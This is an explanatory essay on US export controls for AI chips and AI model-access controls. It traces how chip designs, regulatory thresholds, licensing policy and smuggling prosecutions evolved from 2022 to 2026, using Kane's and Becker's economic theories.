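# How controls on AI chips and AI models tighten as they are evaded

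## How export controls and access controls work, and why evasion changes them

Export controls on AI chips are government rules about which foreign buyers may obtain specialised AI processors. They limit access to compute, the processing power used to train and run large AI models. Model-access controls are rules about who may use a finished model, based on location, ownership, identity or purpose, and AI companies write most of them. The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. People and firms restricted by chip or model-access controls have looked for ways around them, and officials and companies have often responded with broader or more intrusive rules. Economists had studied the same sequence in banking regulation and drug enforcement decades earlier, and their theories apply to chips better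 in some respects than in others.

### From the chip designer to the model user

A designer such as Nvidia or AMD draws the circuits of an AI chip and sells the product, but a foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures it with machines from a handful of toolmakers. Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron provide high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the processor, and a packaging plant joins the two into one unit. Server makers mount several units in a machine and sell the machines, directly or through distributors, to data centre operators. An operator may train its own AI models on the machines or, as a cloud provider, rent them out by the hour. The model user, at the end of the chain, reaches a trained model through an app or a programming interface and may never learn which chips it runs on.

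Companies at every link in the supply chain can refuse service. A foundry can turn away a chip designer, and memory and packaging firms can turn down an order. The designer can refuse to supply a server maker, the server maker can refuse a distributor, and a data-centre operator can refuse a tenant. A cloud provider can close an account, and an AI company can block a user. These companies differ mainly in how much they know about the party they might refuse. A foundry has few customers and handles every design. A server maker that sells to a distributor doesn't know who the distributor's customers are unless it asks. A cloud provider may know little more than a customer's company name and means of payment. Rule-writers try to close this gap with know-your-customer checks, which require a seller to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product.

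Governments have concentrated on hardware because it is easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and pass on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them. Large clusters of chips also draw enough power to be conspicuous, their performance is measurable, and few firms can make them. Open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters, are the hardest to control because nobody can refuse access after publication. The same paper lists "diversion, evasion, circumvention, and decoupling" among the risks of governing AI through compute. Diversion is the movement of goods from their declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one.

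### Licences, lists and foreign-made goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls. It keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, which is 3A090 for advanced AI chips. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. An applicant who wants to export AI chips must attach a purchase order and state the total processing power of the shipment, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order, according to the regulations as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile. Officials then review the application under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case judgement or a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban but can be waived by officials.

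A rule against advanced chips needs a measure of "advanced". The American one is total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers' datasheets count one such computation as two operations. A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers thus has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which happens to be the main threshold in the rule. If the same chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, as many do, its TPP is again 4,800, so a seller gains nothing by quoting a different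 number format. The formula leaves out how quickly a chip moves data to and from memory or to other chips, and a designer can therefore cut TPP while keeping much of what makes a chip useful.

The Entity List restricts buyers rather than goods. It names foreign parties to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. For most of its history it covered only the names and addresses on it, so listed parties could try to buy through aliases and subsidiaries. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the American design-software company Cadence paid $140 million in penalties and forfeitures in 2025 over sales to one such customer. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know the customer was an alias of a listed Chinese military university.

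US export controls also cover some goods that never enter the United States. Under the de minimis rules, a foreign-made product is covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, commonly a quarter. The foreign direct product rules can cover a product with no American parts if it was made with American technology or software, or in a plant built around equipment derived from them. These rules let US officials forbid a Taiwanese foundry from supplying a Chinese customer. Companies do misjudge how far the controls extend. Bosch paid about $36 million in June 2026 because two German subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with sensors and software from plants that relied on such equipment. BIS blamed a compliance team that was too small and inexpert to absorb a rule dating from 2020. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking tools, paid about $252 million in February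 2026 after it moved assembly to South Korea and wrongly concluded that the finished machines counted as foreign.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also made some firms in the supply chain gatekeepers. Under its January 2025 due-diligence rule, a foundry or packaging firm must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the most tightly controlled class. It can overcome the presumption if an approved or authorised designer vouches for the chip's performance. Broadly, it can also do so if the foundry or an approved packager attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS specified that the customer's own word is not enough.

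### Four responses to a control

Much of the argument about whether controls "work" runs together four things that differ in law and in remedy.

| Term | Meaning | Example with chips | Example with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Getting the restricted good or service by breaking the rule | A trader declares a firm in a third country as the final buyer, then ships the servers on to China | A user in a barred country opens an account under a false identity |
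| Avoidance | Getting much the same benefit within the letter of the rule | A designer sells a chip that falls just under the performance limit | A company uses a subsidiary in a permitted country, where the terms of service look only at location |
| Substitution | Replacing the restricted good with one the controller does not control | A Chinese laboratory buys processors from Huawei | A developer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own hardware |
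| Escalation | A widening or tightening of the control in response to any of these | BIS redraws its performance limits a year after first setting them | A provider that blocked certain countries also bars firms whose owners are in those countries |

The chip example of escalation is *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023), a rule in which BIS replaced the technical criteria of October 2022 with simpler and broader ones. The boundaries between the categories can move. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips might itself violate US export rules, which would turn a case of substitution into one of evasion. A single project may also combine categories. A developer who opens accounts under false names to train a rival model on another model's answers is evading a control to build a substitute.

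The most important distinction for the controller is between evasion and avoidance. An agency can prosecute an evader under the existing rule, but it has no case against an avoider and can only respond by changing the rule.

### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Edward Kane, an American economist of banking, called this sequence the regulatory dialectic. His conference slides, *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (Kane, 2011), describe it as regulation, followed by avoidance and lobbying, followed by re-regulation, which becomes the next rule to avoid. *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane, 2013) gives the fullest statement, arguing that the game between regulators and firms has "no stationary equilibrium". Regulators tend to trail, it argues, because avoidance and lobbying are quick and inventive, while re-regulation usually takes considerable time. An earlier paper, *Accelerating Inflation,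 Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (Kane, 1981), had argued that when technology and markets change fast, the managers of regulated firms adapt faster than the agencies that oversee them, and a traditional style of regulation can break down altogether.

Whether a rule holds depends on the cost of getting around it. Kane (1984), in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition*, illustrates this with a law that forbids one firm to sell two financial products. Suppose two separate firms can supply the products for 10, one firm could supply both for 8, and the cheapest legal workaround costs 3. Joint supply then costs 11, so firms supply the products separately and the rule holds. If better computers cut the cost of joint production to 7 and the workaround to 2, joint supply costs 9, and the rule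 fails even though its wording hasn't changed. For a chip designer, the equivalent of the workaround cost is the expense of a redesign plus whatever customers lose by using a weaker chip. When the forgone sales are worth more than that, the designer can be expected to make a compliant chip just below the threshold.

Kane based the theory on American banks, and the chip trade differs from banking in ways that both help and hinder the regulator. BIS can move faster than a bank regulator because its rules are exempt from the usual requirement of advance notice and public comment, and it has often made them binding immediately. But Kane's banks are based in the country that regulates them and mostly obey the law, whereas a smuggling network may operate entirely abroad. Lobbying also takes an extra form, because the excluded buyers' government can bargain for a softer rule by offering or withholding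 something in trade.

The theory predicts the order of moves but is vague about their size, so it can't be used to tell whether the next round of avoidance will make a rule ineffective or only weaken it. Estimating the size of moves requires evidence from prices and penalties. The theory is also hard to refute, because any period without a move can be interpreted as the interval before the next one.

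### Becker and the economics of deterrence

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats a lawbreaker as someone who makes an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With an income Y from the offence, a probability p of conviction and a punishment whose money equivalent is f, the expected utility is

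p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Raising either p or f lowers it. Which has the larger effect depends on the offender's attitude to risk. For the same percentage increase, offenders who like risk respond more to a higher probability, those who dislike risk respond more to a harsher punishment, and risk-neutral offenders respond equally to both.

Becker also asked how much enforcement a society should want, and concluded that it should want less than the maximum. He adds up the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the social cost of punishing them, and looks for the p and f that minimise the total. Because catching people is expensive, some offences normally still take place at that minimum, and some offenders go unpunished. For chip controls, the total should also include the burden on lawful trade. BIS estimated that its January 2025 due-diligence rule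 would add only 375 licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions, but that count leaves out sales that a buyer or seller gave up on.

A small model shows how the two sides interact. Let a smuggler pay 1 for a chip and sell it for 1 + m, where m is the markup that scarcity allows. With probability p the authorities catch the shipment, and the smuggler loses the goods and pays a penalty f on top. Expected profit per chip is

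(1 − p)(1 + m) − 1 − pf = m − p(m + 1 + f),

which reaches zero at a detection probability of

p* = m / (m + 1 + f).

Smuggling is profitable below p* and loses money above it. The cost formula in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) gives the same result if the goods cost 1 and the smuggler spends nothing on concealment.

With a markup of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, p* is 0.5/2.5, or 20 per cent. Suppose officials are catching one shipment in five, so smuggling only just breaks even, and the government then widens its ban to goods that buyers had been getting lawfully. Officials still catch one shipment in five, but scarcity doubles the markup to 1. This raises p* to 1/3, or 33 per cent, and smuggling now earns an average of 0.4 per chip. To bring that back to zero, officials must catch a third of shipments or triple the penalty to 3. Widening the ban without more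 policing has therefore raised the reward for evading it. New smugglers will enter, and if they can find enough chips to sell, they will push the markup back down to 0.5. Average profit will then be zero again, but the volume of smuggling will be larger than before.

More policing under an unchanged ban works differently. If the authorities raise detection from 20 to 33 per cent, smugglers quit until the price rises from 1.5 to 2, the lowest price at which those who remain can cover their losses. Smugglers who get through then make a profit of 1 per chip, up from 0.5. Becker and colleagues found that harsher punishment has the same effect. Average profits in a competitive trade stay at zero, while the profits of those who escape punishment rise. Reports of high margins on smuggled chips are therefore weak evidence that enforcement is failing, since effective enforcement would also raise those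 margins.

Quantity distinguishes the two, and it depends on how readily buyers stop buying as the price rises. Becker and colleagues put the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at about −0.5, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in price cuts purchases by half a per cent. At that elasticity, a price rise from 1.5 to 2 reduces purchases by about 13 per cent but increases buyers' total spending by about 15 per cent, so enforcement draws more resources into smuggling even as it shrinks the trade. With an elasticity of −1.5, purchases fall by 35 per cent and spending by 13 per cent. Good substitutes make demand more elastic and also limit the markup. If a domestic chip does the same work for 1.6, nobody will pay a smuggler more than that, and p* cannot exceed 23 per cent.

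The model also bears on Becker's choice between probability and severity. From the starting point above, doubling the penalty reduces the smuggler's expected profit by 0.2 per chip, while doubling the detection rate reduces it by 0.5, because the smuggler loses the goods and the sale with every extra seizure, as well as paying the fine. When the cargo is valuable relative to likely penalties, more inspection deters smuggling more than heavier fines do, though it also costs the government more.

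The model sets no limit on capacity, but a real smuggler can obtain and move only so many servers, and a high markup cannot produce chips that distributors do not have. It counts prison only as a sum of money. Becker converts a sentence into lost earnings plus the value a person places on freedom. That sum varies from person to person and is almost nothing for an organiser whom no American court can reach. The model is also static, whereas in practice smugglers learn which declarations pass unquestioned and investigators learn which addresses keep recurring. Becker and colleagues capture part of this by letting the detection rate rise with government effort and fall with what smugglers spend on hiding, and they find that heavier penalties lead smugglers to spend more on hiding.

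### Controls also loosen

Neither theory implies that every breach brings a tighter rule. In Becker's theory, a government stops adding enforcement when the next arrest would cost more than the harm it prevents. In Kane's, a loophole can become too popular to close. His example is a network of more than 3,000 institutions that splits large deposits among many banks so that each piece stays under the federal insurance limit. He argues that such wide use amounts to a squatter's right, because authorities dislike undoing what many people already use.

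Since 2025 the United States has both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and was to govern both large clusters of chips and what BIS called the "most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models". In May 2025, two days before full compliance was due, the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Miller & Chevalier reported in mid-2026 that the rule was still in the regulations but that BIS was not enforcing it. The written controls are therefore broader than those applied in practice. The older licence requirements for buyers headquartered in China stayed in force. In January 2026 the administration loosened controls further by moving some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on security,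 testing and production.

In the break-even model, a licence of that kind works against smuggling because lawful supply lowers the markup. If m drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the break-even detection rate falls from 20 to 11 per cent with no extra inspectors. However, the buyers whom the control was meant to hold back get the chips. A government can also narrow a control while putting more effort into enforcing it, and BIS has been adding inspectors. It received $44 million more for enforcement in fiscal 2026 and has requested a further $215 million for 2027, enough to more than double its enforcement team.

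The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case of an escalation that stalled. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, to counter diversion through subsidiaries. Less than two months later, it suspended the rule during trade talks with China. BIS added 143 entities to the list itself in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. The rule takes effect again on November 10, 2026, unless BIS acts before then.

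## Performance limits and the chips designed to pass them

The American limits on AI chips show Kane's sequence of regulation, avoidance and re-regulation clearly, because nearly every move has a date and a number. BIS announced the first limits on October 7, 2022, and applied them to chips from October 21. A chip needed a licence for China only if it had both a processing power of at least 4,800, in the units that BIS later named TPP, and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes interconnect speed as the total rate at which a chip sends and receives data, excluding its links to memory. BIS cared about interconnect because developers split the training of a large model across many chips, which must exchange results constantly. In the Federal Register notice, BIS also asked the public whether "a broader or different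 scope of control" was warranted.

### The A800 and H800

Both thresholds closely matched the A100, then Nvidia's main chip for training AI models. In November 2022, about a month after the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its interconnect cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The company had been able to prepare since August, when it learned that its best chips would need licences. By March 2023 it had made the H800 in the same way from the newer and much faster H100.

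The following figures come from Nvidia's published specifications. TPP is the 16-bit speed multiplied by 16, since datasheet speeds already include the formula's factor of 2. The speeds are for dense matrices, as the rule requires. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that half the entries in a matrix are zero.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
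|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |

The A800 lost none of the A100's processing power, and the H800 had more than three times the TPP threshold. Both were legal because the 2022 rule restricted only chips that met both its processing-power and interconnect thresholds. A designer who wanted to sell in China could therefore stay below just one of them, and chose interconnect because reducing it hurt customers less. Slower interconnect makes training on a large cluster less efficient, but engineers can recover part of the loss by arranging the work so that chips communicate less.

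### Performance density and the H20

BIS released its revision on October 17, 2023, a year after the original rule and about eleven months after the A800 appeared. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) reported that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule, which took effect on November 17, dropped the interconnect test and so covered the A800 and H800, both of which exceeded the 4,800 limit.

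A designer could get around a limit on TPP alone by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Half an A100 would have a TPP of about 2,500, well under 4,800, and a customer could buy twice as many. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern transistors. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992/826, or about 6.0. Each half would have the same density.

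Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if it has

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

A less restricted class covers chips with

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

An exporter of chips in this class to China could notify BIS and wait 25 days while US agencies decided whether to object. The tests are joined by "or", so a chip is controlled if it meets any one of them.

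The H20 passed all of them. News reports described it in November 2023, within weeks of the new rule, and Nvidia sold it in China during 2024. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100 with most of the processing power disabled, which gives a density of 2.9, about 9 per cent below the 3.2 threshold. The density test therefore raised Nvidia's costs, because Nvidia had to use a full-sized H100 die for a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. But because BIS had dropped the interconnect test, Nvidia could give the H20 the full interconnect bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second, which it had reduced for the H800.

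Nvidia also made a version of a gaming graphics card that fit the limits. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, provided their total processing performance (TPP) was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023 the company introduced the RTX 4090D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

Manufacturers design chips to fall just under a limit because a chip at 99 per cent of it is worth nearly as much to a customer as one at 101 per cent, but only the second needs a licence. Lowering the limit reduces the performance of the best chip they can sell freely, but they still have the same reason to make it. A fixed limit also becomes outdated as chips improve, as Cold War limits on computers did. Adding more tests is more effective because each one gives designers less room, but they can still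 compete on whatever the tests leave out, such as memory in the case of the H20.

### Why the H20 was good at running models

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory and perform about two operations with each. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so one pass through the parameters takes 17.5 milliseconds. The 140 billion operations take less than half a millisecond at the H20's 8-bit speed of 296 trillion per second. The processor spends most of its time waiting for memory, so extra processing power would hardly help. For a single user, the H20 could produce up to 57 tokens per second, while the H100, with slower memory, could produce up to 48.

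The H20's advantage disappears as the operator serves more users at once. The chip can read the parameters once for a whole batch of users, but it must do more arithmetic for each additional user. On these figures, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users for the H20 and about 295 for the H100. The H100 is also faster at processing long prompts and at training, because in both cases the chip can handle many tokens together. The calculation leaves out the data that a model keeps on each conversation, which the chip must also store and read. Including it would favour the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the usual H100.

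John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, made the same point about memory in a July 2025 letter. He wrote that the H20 was well ahead of anything Huawei could make, particularly in high-bandwidth memory, which he called critical for running models (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, 2025). TPP was a reasonable measure of a chip's value for training but a poor measure of its value for running a finished model.

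### The H20 ban and its reversal

The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, about 18 months after the rule it was designed to pass. Officials notified the manufacturers directly instead of publishing a new limit. Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The requirement therefore covered properties that TPP doesn't measure. AMD's MI308 needed a licence too. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that officials told Nvidia that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

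Since 2022 BIS has restricted supplies to any Chinese supercomputer, defined as a computer that can perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, or 100 quadrillion at 64 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. An H20 performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so roughly 4,500 of them in that space would qualify. A chip that is legal to export on its own could therefore be illegal to supply for a large enough cluster, but only if the exporter knew what the customer was building.

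The ban lasted three months. In mid-July 2025 Nvidia and AMD announced that the government had promised to approve licences for the H20 and the MI308. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, links this to a trade truce in which Washington lifted several export controls and China allowed more sales of rare-earth minerals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier denied that chips were part of any such exchange, but he now called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". The reversal is therefore poor evidence that officials had changed their minds about the H20's military value.

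### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received a 25 per cent share. According to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), he argued that the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. BIS issued a rule adopting the policy on January 15, 2026, nine months after the H20 ban. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20.

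The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge licence applications but kept the old thresholds, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more still needs a licence. A chip with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second can now receive case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well inside both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS names, performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900. BIS appears to have set the limit to fit an existing product, whereas Nvidia had designed the A800 and H20 to fit existing limits.

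Applicants for case-by-case review must meet three main groups of conditions.

A volume cap limits the processing power exported to China and Macau to half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS counts both amounts separately for each product, from its first commercial sale in the United States to the date of the application. If an American manufacturer had sold a million units of a chip at home, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap rises as the manufacturer sells more at home. It also excludes any new chip designed only for China, because that chip would have no American sales. The applicant must also certify that the exports won't delay American orders or take up foundry capacity needed for American customers.

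Before each shipment to China, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test the chips on US soil, although it may test a sample from each batch. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the deal. It confirms that the chips' processing power, memory and interconnect don't exceed the figures in the application. Because the testing takes place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan must pass through the country on their way to China, and the US government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they enter.

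The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and how it will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The applicant must name remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. It must also certify that the chips aren't for military use. A buyer that rents out computing power needs permission from BIS to pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users.

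The laboratory test is the easiest of these to verify, because it happens in the United States before the chips leave. The customer checks depend on what a buyer in China tells an American seller, and on whether BIS can confirm it after delivery. BIS may verify the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". Chips sold through the new channel must also be exported from the United States to a user in China or Macau. Officials still presume denial if the buyer is an overseas subsidiary of a Chinese company.

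### Approvals and deliveries

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data that the government normally keeps confidential. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that companies had applied to send 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. The approvals included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approvals, which the former US official Chris McGuire called "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*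 (2026). The export rules define military end users separately, and being on the Pentagon's list doesn't by itself rule out a licence.

Deliveries were far smaller, at least at first. Nvidia had told Chinese clients that it hoped to start shipping by mid-February 2026, beginning with 40,000 to 80,000 chips, but by May it had delivered none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Mathur found that orders for several large buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, were still marked "not shipped" in the committee's data.

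Sales then rose. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. The figure covers all licensed data-centre products of the Hopper generation, including the H200. On November 17, however, Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) also cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

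The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with the others. If the quarter's sales had covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price of an H200. Either most of the chips were unsold or sold in a different quarter, or the count is wrong. The chips would also have had to arrive after Kessler's testimony in July. The number of H200s in use in China under these licences is uncertain, but the evidence suggests it is well below the number approved.

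### Are hardware limits futile?

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that better software defeats limits on hardware. Its main evidence is Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s. Gupta and colleagues checked this against the published training code, which used software that runs only on Nvidia chips and a communication method that Nvidia reserves for its data-centre products. The code is consistent with Tencent's account, but it doesn't show exactly which chip was used.

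Gupta and colleagues then show how Tencent made the most of weaker chips. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token and so needs less arithmetic than a conventional model of the same size. Tencent trained it with 16-bit numbers where possible, which are faster to process and use less memory than 32-bit ones. It also divided the model's parameters and intermediate results among many chips, which exchanged data directly rather than through a slower general-purpose processor. Gupta and colleagues expect manufacturers to keep making chips just below each new limit, and Chinese developers to keep finding ways to use them. They would prefer the government to identify dangerous uses of AI and regularly test how capable models trained on restricted hardware are at each one.

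The paper shows that a capable Chinese company could train a competitive open-weight model on chips that the United States allowed it to buy. It doesn't show how much the limits hindered Tencent, because it gives neither the number of H20s nor the length of the training run. It also puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, which is far too high for training. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, and Tom's Hardware reports that the H100 is between 3.3 and 6.69 times as fast in the number formats used for AI. At the higher ratio, Tencent would have needed almost seven H20s to do the arithmetic of one H100, plus extra servers and electricity. American companies can use the same software techniques on better chips, so the techniques alone don't remove the American advantage.

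Moolenaar bases his argument for limits on quantity. He estimated that Huawei's manufacturing partner would produce 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2025, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. The Huawei figure is based on output staying at the previous year's level. Even if actual output was several times higher, imports on the scale of the 2026 approvals would add substantially to China's total supply. He proposed a limit that stays just above what China can make in volume and rises as Chinese chips improve. Manufacturers would still design chips just below such a limit, but those chips would add less to what Chinese buyers could get at home.

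The 3.4 million chips requested in six months are also evidence against the claim that the controls are futile. Companies wouldn't seek that many if software had made better hardware unnecessary. The figure probably overstates demand, since applying takes little effort and a company that expects to get only part of its request has reason to ask for more.

Chip companies accept that hardware matters and argue that refusing to sell it helps their competitors. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a "failure" that had turned Huawei into Nvidia's main Chinese rival. On this view, each Nvidia chip sold in China takes a sale from Huawei and keeps Chinese programmers using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Kessler similarly said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains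 steam* (2026) reports that the administration also described the chips as generations behind the latest technology. In January 2026 the H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's B200, with a little under half its TPP.

Critics in Congress compare the H200 with what China can make. At a House hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses played down the idea that China was about to overtake the United States in AI but warned that more American chips could speed up China's military and AI programmes, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had already introduced a bill that would require the government to notify Congress before such sales and let Congress block them. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports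 that the bill would cover any chip at least as capable as the H20.

The industry's case depends on Chinese companies being free to choose Nvidia, but Beijing has restricted H200 imports to encourage them to buy domestic processors. If Beijing admits American chips only where Chinese ones fall short, the sales will add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei.

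## Smuggling through third countries

Chinese buyers who want chips above the American limits, or chips without the conditions attached to a licence, have also turned to smugglers. Until November 2026, an American company needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China but could ship them to most customers in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without one. According to US prosecutors, traders exploited this by declaring a Southeast Asian firm as the final buyer and then sending the servers on to China. This is evasion because it depends on lying to manufacturers or customs officers. The United States has prosecuted some of the traders and changed its rules.

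### The American prosecutions

On December 8, 2025, the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, the Justice Department announced that an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper had broken up a ring smuggling the same chip. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out that Trump's announcement overshadowed the department's. Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers, and wire transfers of more than $50 million from China helped pay for the goods.

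Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million of the $160 million in chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said investigators had kept roughly $100 million more from going overseas. He described Hsu's conviction as the first in an AI diversion case, KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports.

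Prosecutors charged two other men in the same operation. They accuse Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, of having workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Prosecutors accuse Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Beijing company, of recruiting people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreeing to tell them not to mention China. Both men pleaded not guilty, and as of March 2026 they faced a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China.

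The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed a Southeast Asian company to order servers in its own name, and that this company had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

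That figure is the value of the orders. Prosecutors haven't given a total for how much of it went to China, but they allege that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for many more countries just after that, which may explain why so much was shipped so quickly.

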